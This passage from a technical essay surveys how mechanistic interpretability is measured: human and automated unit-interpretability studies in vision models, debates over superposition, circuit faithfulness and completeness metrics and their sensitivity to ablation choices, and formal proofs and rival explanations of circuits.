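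Trott argues that this would still matter even if automatic tools could soon find the circuits in each new model from scratch, because researchers would have a huge pile of separate results and would still need a way to describe how the models resemble each other.

### Single units as a yardstick for architectures

Researchers have also used the smallest part, the single unit, to compare whole architectures. In a convolutional network, a unit is usually a channel, which is one detector applied across the whole image. If one design's units are easier to interpret than another's, that design may be easier to understand.

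An early example is Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. It compares where in an image a unit is active with regions people have labelled as, say, a dog or a striped texture. If the two overlap enough, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists it among early work that found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts. The method's weakness is that a unit can detect something nobody labelled.

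*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested people instead of using fixed labels. The study covered 767 randomly chosen units from nine image models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 answers.

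With natural images as the examples, people got about 80% right for every model. Most differences between the models were not statistically significant, and none of the models was easier to read than GoogLeNet, by then almost a decade old. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer did worse. More parameters, more training data and better classification accuracy didn't help.

The 80% sounds better than it is, because guessing gives 50%. If people understand the unit on a share $k$ of the trials and guess on the rest, they score

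$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}$$

so a score of 0.8 means real understanding on only 60% of trials. These were also the easiest possible trials, since the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least. When the researchers chose less extreme images, performance fell dramatically.

The human study cost at least $12,000. A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a formula. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the new images, $E^+$ and $E^-$ the strongly and weakly activating examples, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity of an image to a set of examples. A separate model, tuned to human judgments of similarity, supplies the numbers. The chance of a right answer is then

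$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ sets how confident the formula is. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

The formula's average scores for whole models correlated with the human ones at 0.98. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human answers would allow. The researchers also used the formula to pick the easiest and hardest units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 before testing 236 new participants, whose answers confirmed the choice.

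"Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans" scored the interpretability of over 70 million units from 835 vision models. Models that classified images better tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appeared during training. A layer's position and width also affected its score, so two studies that sample different layers may rank the same architectures differently.

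A later paper, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), also reports low readability for vision transformers. But it finds low readability in smaller, less accurate convolutional models too, which doesn't fit a simple trade-off between accuracy and readability. It also finds that training with a penalty for dense activations improves readability, so differences in readability between models don't necessarily come from architecture.

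How many units does such a comparison need? In a pilot on 80 neurons from the vision model DINOv2, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that it is better to test more neurons than to test each one more thoroughly. Random samples of 10 neurons gave averages that varied by 0.029 around the score for all 80, and samples of 60 varied by only 0.006. The second figure is a little flattering, because 60 of the 80 neurons are bound to give nearly the same average as the full 80. For a sample of $n$ out of 80,

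$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma_u}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{80-n}{79}}$$

where $\sigma_u$ is how much neurons differ from one another. The pilot's numbers imply a $\sigma_u$ of about 0.1. In a network with many thousands of neurons the second square root is close to 1, and a sample of 60 would have an error of about 0.013. That is still small enough to reveal a large difference between two architectures.

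### Superposition and the last layer of InceptionV1

For years many researchers thought that single units were the wrong part to study, because of superposition. In superposition, a layer fits in more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are only almost at right angles to one another. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$ (of length 1), the activations are $h = \sum_i f_i d_i$. Reading feature $i$ back out gives

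$$d_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The last sum is interference from the other features. It stays small if few features are present at once, so a network can fit in many rare features with little interference. The features that share a neuron then need not be related.

A neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic, but that alone doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other possible causes. The simplest is that the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and the features don't interfere.

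The early evidence came from very few networks. The best-known examples were InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, its car-and-dog circuit and its seemingly unreadable last layer. Results from language models seemed similar. In a one-layer model that an Anthropic team studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project the same year rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

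Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now argues that the last layer of InceptionV1 misled the field. Cammarata says problems with the architecture made the later layers overflow, and weak tools made them look even worse. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network, whose last layer has 99–100% readable neurons, across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible throughout. A neuron that covers many kinds of car in the small versions splits into several neurons for specific cars in the large ones. Under superposition, a network short of space would combine unrelated things, but these networks merged related ones.

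Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron builds on what it already detects to detect related things. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then also detected "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the fronts of cars activate it, while round faces and wheels suppress it. Explanations like this call for caution, since a clever observer can find something in common between almost any set of pictures, but this one can be tested on new images. A new V-shaped object should activate the neuron, and a new round one should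 suppress it.

Cammarata tested superposition directly by cutting one of the early layers of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. All ten neurons were readable, although superposition seems to predict that they would be unreadable mixtures of features. One, for instance, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence that a network short of neurons doesn't have to mix unrelated features. I am less sure that it is evidence against superposition in general, because superposition is supposed to work for features that rarely occur together, and nearly every photograph contains curves.

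### The critics

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises some sceptical reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

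Hilton's figure and Cammarata's estimate that 90% of neuron responses have one main function could both be right, just as a person can know what every word in a book means without following its argument.

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, offers firmer evidence, but from one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. The descriptions also did well on a harder test. When they were used to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing that neuron.

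*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the anonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), checks how far the first result generalises. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep active per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. The largest model is therefore cleaner by share, but anyone tracing a single prediction in it has about twenty times as many neurons to deal with.

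Other recent work supports Cammarata's view of neurons but doesn't necessarily support the rejection of superposition. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, but expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need to compress is greater. If that is right, researchers could interpret every neuron in a transformer and still find features packed together in the residual stream.

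### Whether the results conflict

The studies of image models appear to contradict each other. In 2023, people found ConvNeXt harder to read than GoogLeNet. According to 高, Cammarata's team can read over 99% of the neurons in the last layer of modern designs such as ConvNeXt, whereas researchers could originally read almost none of those in GoogLeNet's last layer.

Much of the difference comes from what they measured. The 2023 study drew units from many layers, while Cammarata's figure is for the last one, where GoogLeNet was at its worst. The crowd workers had 18 example images and a few practice trials, whereas Cammarata had years of experience and much better tools. The numbers are also on different scales. The 2023 figure is the share of correct answers, while Cammarata's is the share of neurons that an expert finds readable. An expert might understand a neuron perfectly even if crowd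 workers answer incorrectly on 40% of its trials.

The automated score is also biased against the kind of neuron Cammarata describes. A unit scores higher if the images that activate it most strongly look alike. A fox's face and a burst of flame don't look much alike, so a perfectly consistent V detector would probably get a low score.

The 2024 study found that better classifiers have less readable units, while Cammarata says, according to 高, that better models are easier to interpret. Different measures may not explain this disagreement. Researchers could test it by giving the 2023 task to new participants, using only last-layer neurons from the original InceptionV1 and from Cammarata's improved version. If Cammarata is right, participants should score much higher on the improved network. If they don't, the 99–100% probably reflects the skill of the people reading the neurons more than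 the network itself.

### Wording a claim so that it can fail

Cammarata presents the title of the essay "Neural networks are already clean" as a working hypothesis. As a claim about networks in general, it is too broad to test, because a defender could dismiss an unreadable network by saying that it was badly designed, that the tools were too weak, or that "clean" meant something else.

To make the claim testable, researchers have to specify which networks and inputs it covers and what result would count against it. For the inputs, testingthewaters asks what texts Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Researchers also have to compare the claim with a rival explanation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue for testing findings against explicit alternatives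 because common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

With thresholds chosen only for illustration, the claim might become:

> This claim covers language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters from at least four developers, including dense transformers, mixture-of-experts models and Mamba models. In each model, a short description of a neuron, written from one set of texts, lets a reader pick, at least 80% of the time, which of two new passages activates the neuron more. This is true for at least 80% of randomly chosen neurons, on both ordinary web text and jailbreak prompts. Descriptions written the same way for random directions in the same layer do at least ten percentage points worse.

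This version could be wrong in several ways. If it failed only for Mamba, researchers could still make the claim about transformers. If it failed only on jailbreaks, the descriptions would be least reliable on the inputs that matter most for safety. If random directions did as well as neurons, the descriptions might still be accurate, but there would be nothing special about neurons.

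## Measuring how much has been explained

Researchers usually report how much of a behaviour remains when they ablate everything except a circuit, and how much remains when they ablate only the circuit. Measuring how much of a whole network they have explained is harder, because they first have to decide what to count.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Let $m$ be a score for the behaviour, such as the average logit difference. As before, $N$ is the whole network and $S$ the part under study. Write $m(S)$ for the score with everything outside $S$ ablated, $m(N \setminus S)$ for the score with only $S$ ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the score with everything ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define faithfulness $F$ and completeness $C$ as

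$$F = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad\qquad C = \frac{m(N \setminus S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has $F = 1$ and $C = 0$, so a lower completeness score is better. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores for subject-verb agreement (continuing "The parents" with "are" rather than "is").

Wang and colleagues explain why faithfulness isn't enough with an imaginary network that contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task. One of them alone is perfectly faithful, but if researchers ablate it, the other still does the task. They therefore proposed a stricter test. Remove any set of components $K$ from both the circuit and the full network, and see whether the two still behave alike:

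$$\big|\,m(S \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)\,\big|$$

The 26-head IOI circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model produced only small gaps between their logit differences when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class, such as the name movers. But a search for the worst set found gaps of up to 3.09, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. A smaller circuit, without the heads that lower the correct answer's logit or take over when others are removed, was about as faithful as the 26-head circuit.

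### How the ablation changes the scores

Zeroing a component removes everything it contributes, while replacing its output with an average removes only what varies between the inputs in the average. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, so a head could still signal that a name should come next, but not which name. Substituting an activation from a single other sentence also keeps that general signal, but it brings in that sentence's names, which can distort the computation in the rest of the network.

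Faithfulness scores can differ a lot depending on what replaces the rest of the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 26 heads with different replacements for everything else. Faithfulness was 0.96 with averages, 0.64 with activations from another sentence, and 0.91 with constants tuned to keep the output close to the model's. So if a circuit scores 0.96 in one architecture and its counterpart scores 0.64 in another, a difference in ablation method alone could explain the gap.

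Measured completeness also depends on the ablation method. Zeroing a circuit can disrupt later layers that rely on its average output, which makes the circuit look more complete than it is.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest evidence comes from tiny transformers whose weights encode a known program. One computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". In this transformer, a connection from the input to an attention head matters only because it gives the head each character's position. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the connection's value with one from another input changes nothing, and the connection looks unnecessary. But setting the value to zero removes the positions and breaks the program.

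Miller and colleagues found that three automatic search methods all recovered the true circuit in such models perfectly when the answer key was based on the same kind of intervention as the methods. Earlier researchers had concluded that the methods missed part of the circuit, but their key listed the connections needed when activations are set to zero. The methods instead replaced activations with those from other inputs, or approximated doing so.

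Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives

$$\frac{3 + 1}{4 + 0.5} \approx 89\% \qquad \text{but averaging the ratios gives} \qquad \frac{75\% + 200\%}{2} = 137.5\%$$

Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts before computing the circuit's score. Miller and colleagues scored each prompt first and then averaged, which gave substantially higher scores. They found that the circuit matches the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts. On a few prompts, the score reached tens of thousands of percent.

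Such extremes are a particular problem for anyone trying to explain a single answer. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, describe a multiple-choice question on which Llama-3.2-1B slightly preferred the wrong options, with a score of −0.04, while the circuit preferred the right one, with a score of 0.10. On a corrupted version of the question the model scored −0.16. The usual formula gives the circuit a faithfulness of 2.15, although it disagrees with the model. Wu and Barez propose a bounded version, where $m'(N)$ is the model's score on the corrupted question:

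$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(N) - m(S)}{m(N) - m'(N)}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

This gives the circuit zero because it differs from the model by more than the corruption does. The formula penalises a circuit equally for doing better or worse than the model.

### Eleven neurons that predict "eat"

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest stay active at each position, which makes the neurons much easier to interpret. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.983. The researchers found a circuit of 11 neurons behind this prediction. Some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", others respond to a hungry character, and later ones make "eat" more likely.

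Their scores are plain ratios of probabilities, with ablated neurons set to zero:

$$F = \frac{P_S(\text{eat})}{P_N(\text{eat})} = 0.956 \qquad\qquad C = \frac{P_{N \setminus S}(\text{eat})}{P_N(\text{eat})} = 0.198$$

Multiplying these by 0.983 turns them back into probabilities. The model gives "eat" a probability of 0.94 with only the 11 neurons working and 0.195 with only those 11 silenced. Silencing 11 random neurons instead leaves it at about 0.98, so the circuit clearly matters.

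A probability of 0.195 is still high for one token among thousands, so something outside the circuit must also make "eat" more likely. The two scores add up to 1.15, and nothing in their definitions makes them add up to 1, so they don't show that the circuit accounts for four fifths of the prediction and the rest of the network for one fifth.

The survivors may not even be neurons. The test silences only neurons, so the attention heads keep running, and unlike Arora and colleagues' formula it doesn't subtract what the network does with every neuron silenced. Suppose "eat" would still have a probability of 0.1 in that case. The completeness score would then be

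$$\frac{0.195 - 0.1}{0.983 - 0.1} \approx 0.11$$

and about half of the surviving probability would have nothing to do with missing neurons.

The faithfulness score also looks better because probabilities can't go above 1. The probability of a token other than "eat" more than triples, from 1.7% in the full model to 6% in the circuit.

Of 16 prompts, 15 reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons, and the median circuit needed 12. Completeness was less consistent. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" with a faithfulness of 0.96, but silencing them left 90% of the word's probability intact. Silencing 20 neurons still left 62%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to redundant pathways. Reporting only faithfulness would make this circuit appear to be the simplest of the 16, although it is one of the least complete.

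### Correct answers and errors

GPT-2 small gets IOI wrong less than 1% of the time, so the usual averages barely reflect its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce these mistakes. They split the prompts by whether the full model was right, then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model in each group, so a different wrong answer did not count as a match.

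They tested IOI in GPT-2 small, a task about completing Python documentation in a four-layer transformer, and science questions and subtraction in models with up to 8 billion parameters. Besides circuits that people found by hand, they used three automatic methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. On IOI, with averages as replacements, the results were:

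| Circuit | Size | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The task has only two possible answers, so random guessing would match half of the model's errors. Most of the circuits match far fewer because they are more accurate than the model they are supposed to explain.

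Matching a model's errors is a stronger test of an explanation than matching its answers overall, because many different mechanisms can produce a correct answer, while a model's particular mistakes depend much more on how it works. The rule "choose the name that occurs once" contains no information about GPT-2 small, but it is always right, so it agrees with the model on 99.1% of Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 test prompts. That is slightly more than the 26-head circuit, which agrees on about 98.8%, but the rule matches none of the model's errors.

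One objection is that errors tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, the gap between them disappeared for one set of science questions in Llama 3.1 8B. There, a circuit with 2% of the connections kept 80% of all correct answers, but only 47% of the close ones and 55% of the errors. The gap remained in every IOI test. But on the Python task, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

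The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. In one of the science tests, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the connections matched 80% of the correct answers but only 54% of the errors.

Zhang and colleagues then repaired the IOI circuit by restoring attention heads at particular positions. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised the share of errors reproduced to at most 41%. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name, with the same loss of correct answers, raised it to 20%. The repaired circuit reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers than the original, so overall agreement hardly changed.

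The repair also showed that some of the errors came from the object in the sentence. The object has nothing to do with who receives it, and the original explanation gives it no role, but it affects the heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. When the researchers replaced information about the object, such as "bone", with information about "snack", the circuit went back to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts.

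This required 63 additional combinations of head and position, which makes the explanation much harder to follow. Matching errors is also a necessary but not sufficient test, since quite different explanations can fit the same answers equally well.

### Whether a task has one circuit

All these scores assume that there is one circuit to find. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this assumption in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them.

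In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for entity binding had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. But a search on an equal mixture of the two tasks returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Nearly all of its connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism.

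The same thing may happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example by changing the grammar or adding a third person to IOI, and tested each variant's circuit on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on both variants. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. In a task with eight boxes, a Qwen circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

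When transfer works in only one direction, one circuit may contain the other, so the 86 one-way pairs don't prove that the mechanisms differ. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence that they do. Those pairs involved IOI and entity binding. Circuits for sequence completion, the task associated with induction heads, worked on every variant in all three models.

This complicates tests of transfer between architectures. If an IOI circuit often fails on a reworded version of IOI in the same model, then a failure in Mamba may have little to do with Mamba's architecture. Researchers would first need to know how often circuits fail across variants of a task within each model.

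### Coverage of the whole network

Coverage can be written as

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{explained}} w_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{all}} w_i}$$

where the items $i$ might be parameters, connections or prompts, and $w_i$ is how much each one counts. The choice can change the result enormously. The IOI circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's attention heads, but only 1.1% of the combinations of head and token position. It contains about 4% of the parameters, since each head has roughly 197,000 and the model 124 million. Even the 4% is generous, because it counts a head as explained when researchers know what it does on one kind of sentence.

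The 11 neurons behind "eat" are an even more extreme case, at 0.03% of the model's 40,960 neurons. But at most 40 neurons can be active at each position, so more than 99.9% are inactive at any given position. Counting the 11 as a share of active neurons would give a larger and more informative figure. Similarly, Wu and Barez found that 1.3% of a model's connections, or about 5,000, could recover about 60% of its performance on an average exam question. Another question may need different connections.

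For sparse autoencoders, the usual measure is loss recovered. Researchers replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text. If $L_N$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss with the reconstruction, and $L_0$ the loss with the activations set to zero, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L_N}$$

Zeroing a whole layer does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. With invented but plausible losses of 12, 2.2 and 2.0 for $L_0$, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ and $L_N$, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss, but a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 is large for a language model. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., OpenAI, 2024) uses a more meaningful measure, the compute needed to train a model that predicts text equally well. With the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features,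 GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features are the ones the model uses. The Sparse Transformer allows a direct check, because each MLP's output is a sum of known vectors, one per active neuron. An SAE reconstructed one layer's output with only 3.8% error, but its features matched the true vectors poorly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 (1 is a perfect match). In a standard test that Arora and colleagues used for circuits built from SAE features, the SAE's reconstruction error can count as a component of the circuit, so a circuit can be faithful partly because it includes something nobody has explained.

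Another measure is the share of prompts that researchers can explain. Anthropic's attribution graphs show which features influenced which as a model produced a single answer. To build them, researchers replace the model's MLPs with a more interpretable dictionary of features that can write to several later layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the Anthropic team tried. The team chose the prompts and judged which insights were satisfying. It also said that its successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Wu and Barez add that these replacements often fail to reproduce the model's activations faithfully.

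A convincing account of how a model reaches an answer can leave out most of the neurons that influence that answer, as in Arora and colleagues' version of one of these cases. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. An automatic search found 257 neurons with a substantial influence on the answer. The researchers picked out 23 of them (9%) with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening five of the groups changed the answer in the expected way.

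### Formal guarantees

Every score so far comes from a finite set of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit stays close to the full network throughout a whole region of inputs. For an image $x$, they require

$$\|f_S(z) - f_N(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x\| \le \epsilon$$

where $f_N$ and $f_S$ are the outputs of the network and the circuit, $\epsilon$ is how far the image may change, and $\delta$ is how much the outputs may differ. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and give it to a verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on what a network can output. Starting from the full network, they remove one component at a time, but only if the verifier can prove that the requirement still holds.

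They compared this with an ordinary search that checks only sampled inputs, using four standard image benchmarks. The circuits from the ordinary search met the requirement throughout the region in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proven circuits always meet it and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 image filters instead of 16 on one benchmark. A similar proof can cover a range of replacement values for the ablated components, so the result no longer depends on replacing them with zero or with one particular average.

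Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things. Suppose a network's output should equal $x_2$, and a circuit computes $x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1$, where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel out, so removing both leaves the correct output, $x_2$. But removing only one copy gives the wrong answer, so a test that removes one component at a time counts each copy as necessary. Every component of a circuit can therefore pass this test even when the circuit is three times as big as it needs to be.

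Proving that a circuit holds for a range of inputs took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, and up to 90 minutes for a range of replacement values, while an ordinary search took less than a second. The tests used small image networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only small changes to particular images, and it doesn't show what the circuit computes.

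Compact proofs come closer to measuring understanding itself. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues introduced them in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. The aim is to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some value. Without any understanding of the model, one can run it on every possible input. With four numbers between 0 and 63, that means

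$$64^4 \approx 16.8 \text{ million}$$

runs. Someone who knows that the model works by attending to the largest number and copying it can instead calculate how badly each step could go wrong, and so cover many inputs at once.

The length of the proof and the accuracy it guarantees both indicate how good the explanation is. A shorter proof requires more understanding, because reasoning about the mechanism has to replace more of the individual checks. If the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to allow for the worst case, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. A vague or incomplete explanation therefore can't score well just because the test inputs happened to suit it.

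These transformers had only one layer. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts, too many to check one by one. A compact proof would have to allow for whatever is left unexplained in every layer, and Gross and colleagues found that such allowances compound even in their small models.

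## Ruling out rival explanations of the same part

A circuit can be faithful, complete and small and still be the wrong thing to look for in another network, because a different explanation of the same part may meet those criteria equally well. Two explanations can both fit GPT-2 small but predict different mechanisms in Mamba. If researchers test only one and don't find the mechanism it predicts in Mamba, they can't tell whether Mamba lacks GPT-2 small's mechanism or whether they misidentified that mechanism in GPT-2 small.

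### Counting the rivals

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs $A$ and $B$ is 1. They considered only explanations that combine logic gates, such as AND and OR.

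Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. One, "where-then-what", is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every sub-network by itself and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They then looked for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

In "what-then-where", researchers start from an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. The team tested two algorithms:

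$$(A \lor B) \land \lnot(A \land B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\lnot A \land B) \lor (A \land \lnot B)$$

The explanation on the left checks for "at least one, but not both", while the one on the right checks for "$B$ alone, or $A$ alone". Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place their steps in the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which is mildly encouraging for language models.

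These counts make the disagreement look worse than it is, because circuits that differ by only one spare connection are counted separately. Méloux and colleagues also tried all 56 candidate formulas on another XOR network of the same size. Four passed, with 12 placements between them, and all four are ways of writing "at least one, but not both". Two of them simply check one of the conditions twice.

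Where-then-what gave 114,230 interpretations of that network, and one pair of neurons shows why there are so many. Each neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. To read a neuron as a logic gate, researchers have to choose a threshold above which it counts as "on". With a low threshold the neuron means "not both", and with a high threshold it means "neither". In one interpretation the first neuron means "not both" and the second means "neither", while in another they swap roles. Both interpretations give XOR, which is 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false.

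An interchange intervention would separate them. Run the network with both inputs at 0, but give the first neuron the activation it has when one input is 1. If that neuron means "not both", it is still on and the answer should stay 0. If it means "neither", it has just switched off and the answer should become 1. (It may really mean neither of these things and just count the inputs, which a search limited to logic gates can't discover.)

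Méloux and colleagues ask whether having several valid explanations matters. It may not, if each one lets researchers predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. That argument is less reassuring for transfer, where researchers need to know what to look for in a network they haven't yet explained.

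### When the map does the work

What-then-where becomes harder to trust when a step of the algorithm is spread over many neurons. Researchers then train an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that rearranges a layer's activations $h$ so that the step occupies a few coordinates. They swap in those coordinates from a run on another input and transform the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h),\, \phi(h_{\text{other}}))\big)$$

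The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Usually $\phi$ is linear, in effect a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any invertible function. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five assumptions:

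- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this works because the activations identify the exact input. A complicated enough map can use them to look up the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, then set the activations so that the network gives the same answer. The success is then mostly due to the map and is very little evidence about how the network works.

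The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. For IOI, Sutter and colleagues used a simple algorithm that checks whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With nonlinear maps, this algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights almost perfectly. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task only at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the beginning of training. Linear maps got close to that only once the model was fully trained. They also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task themselves.

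A sufficiently flexible map could therefore match Mamba to GPT-2 small's algorithm even if Mamba doesn't use it. Anyone making this comparison should put the same limits on the maps for both models and also try them on an untrained Mamba.

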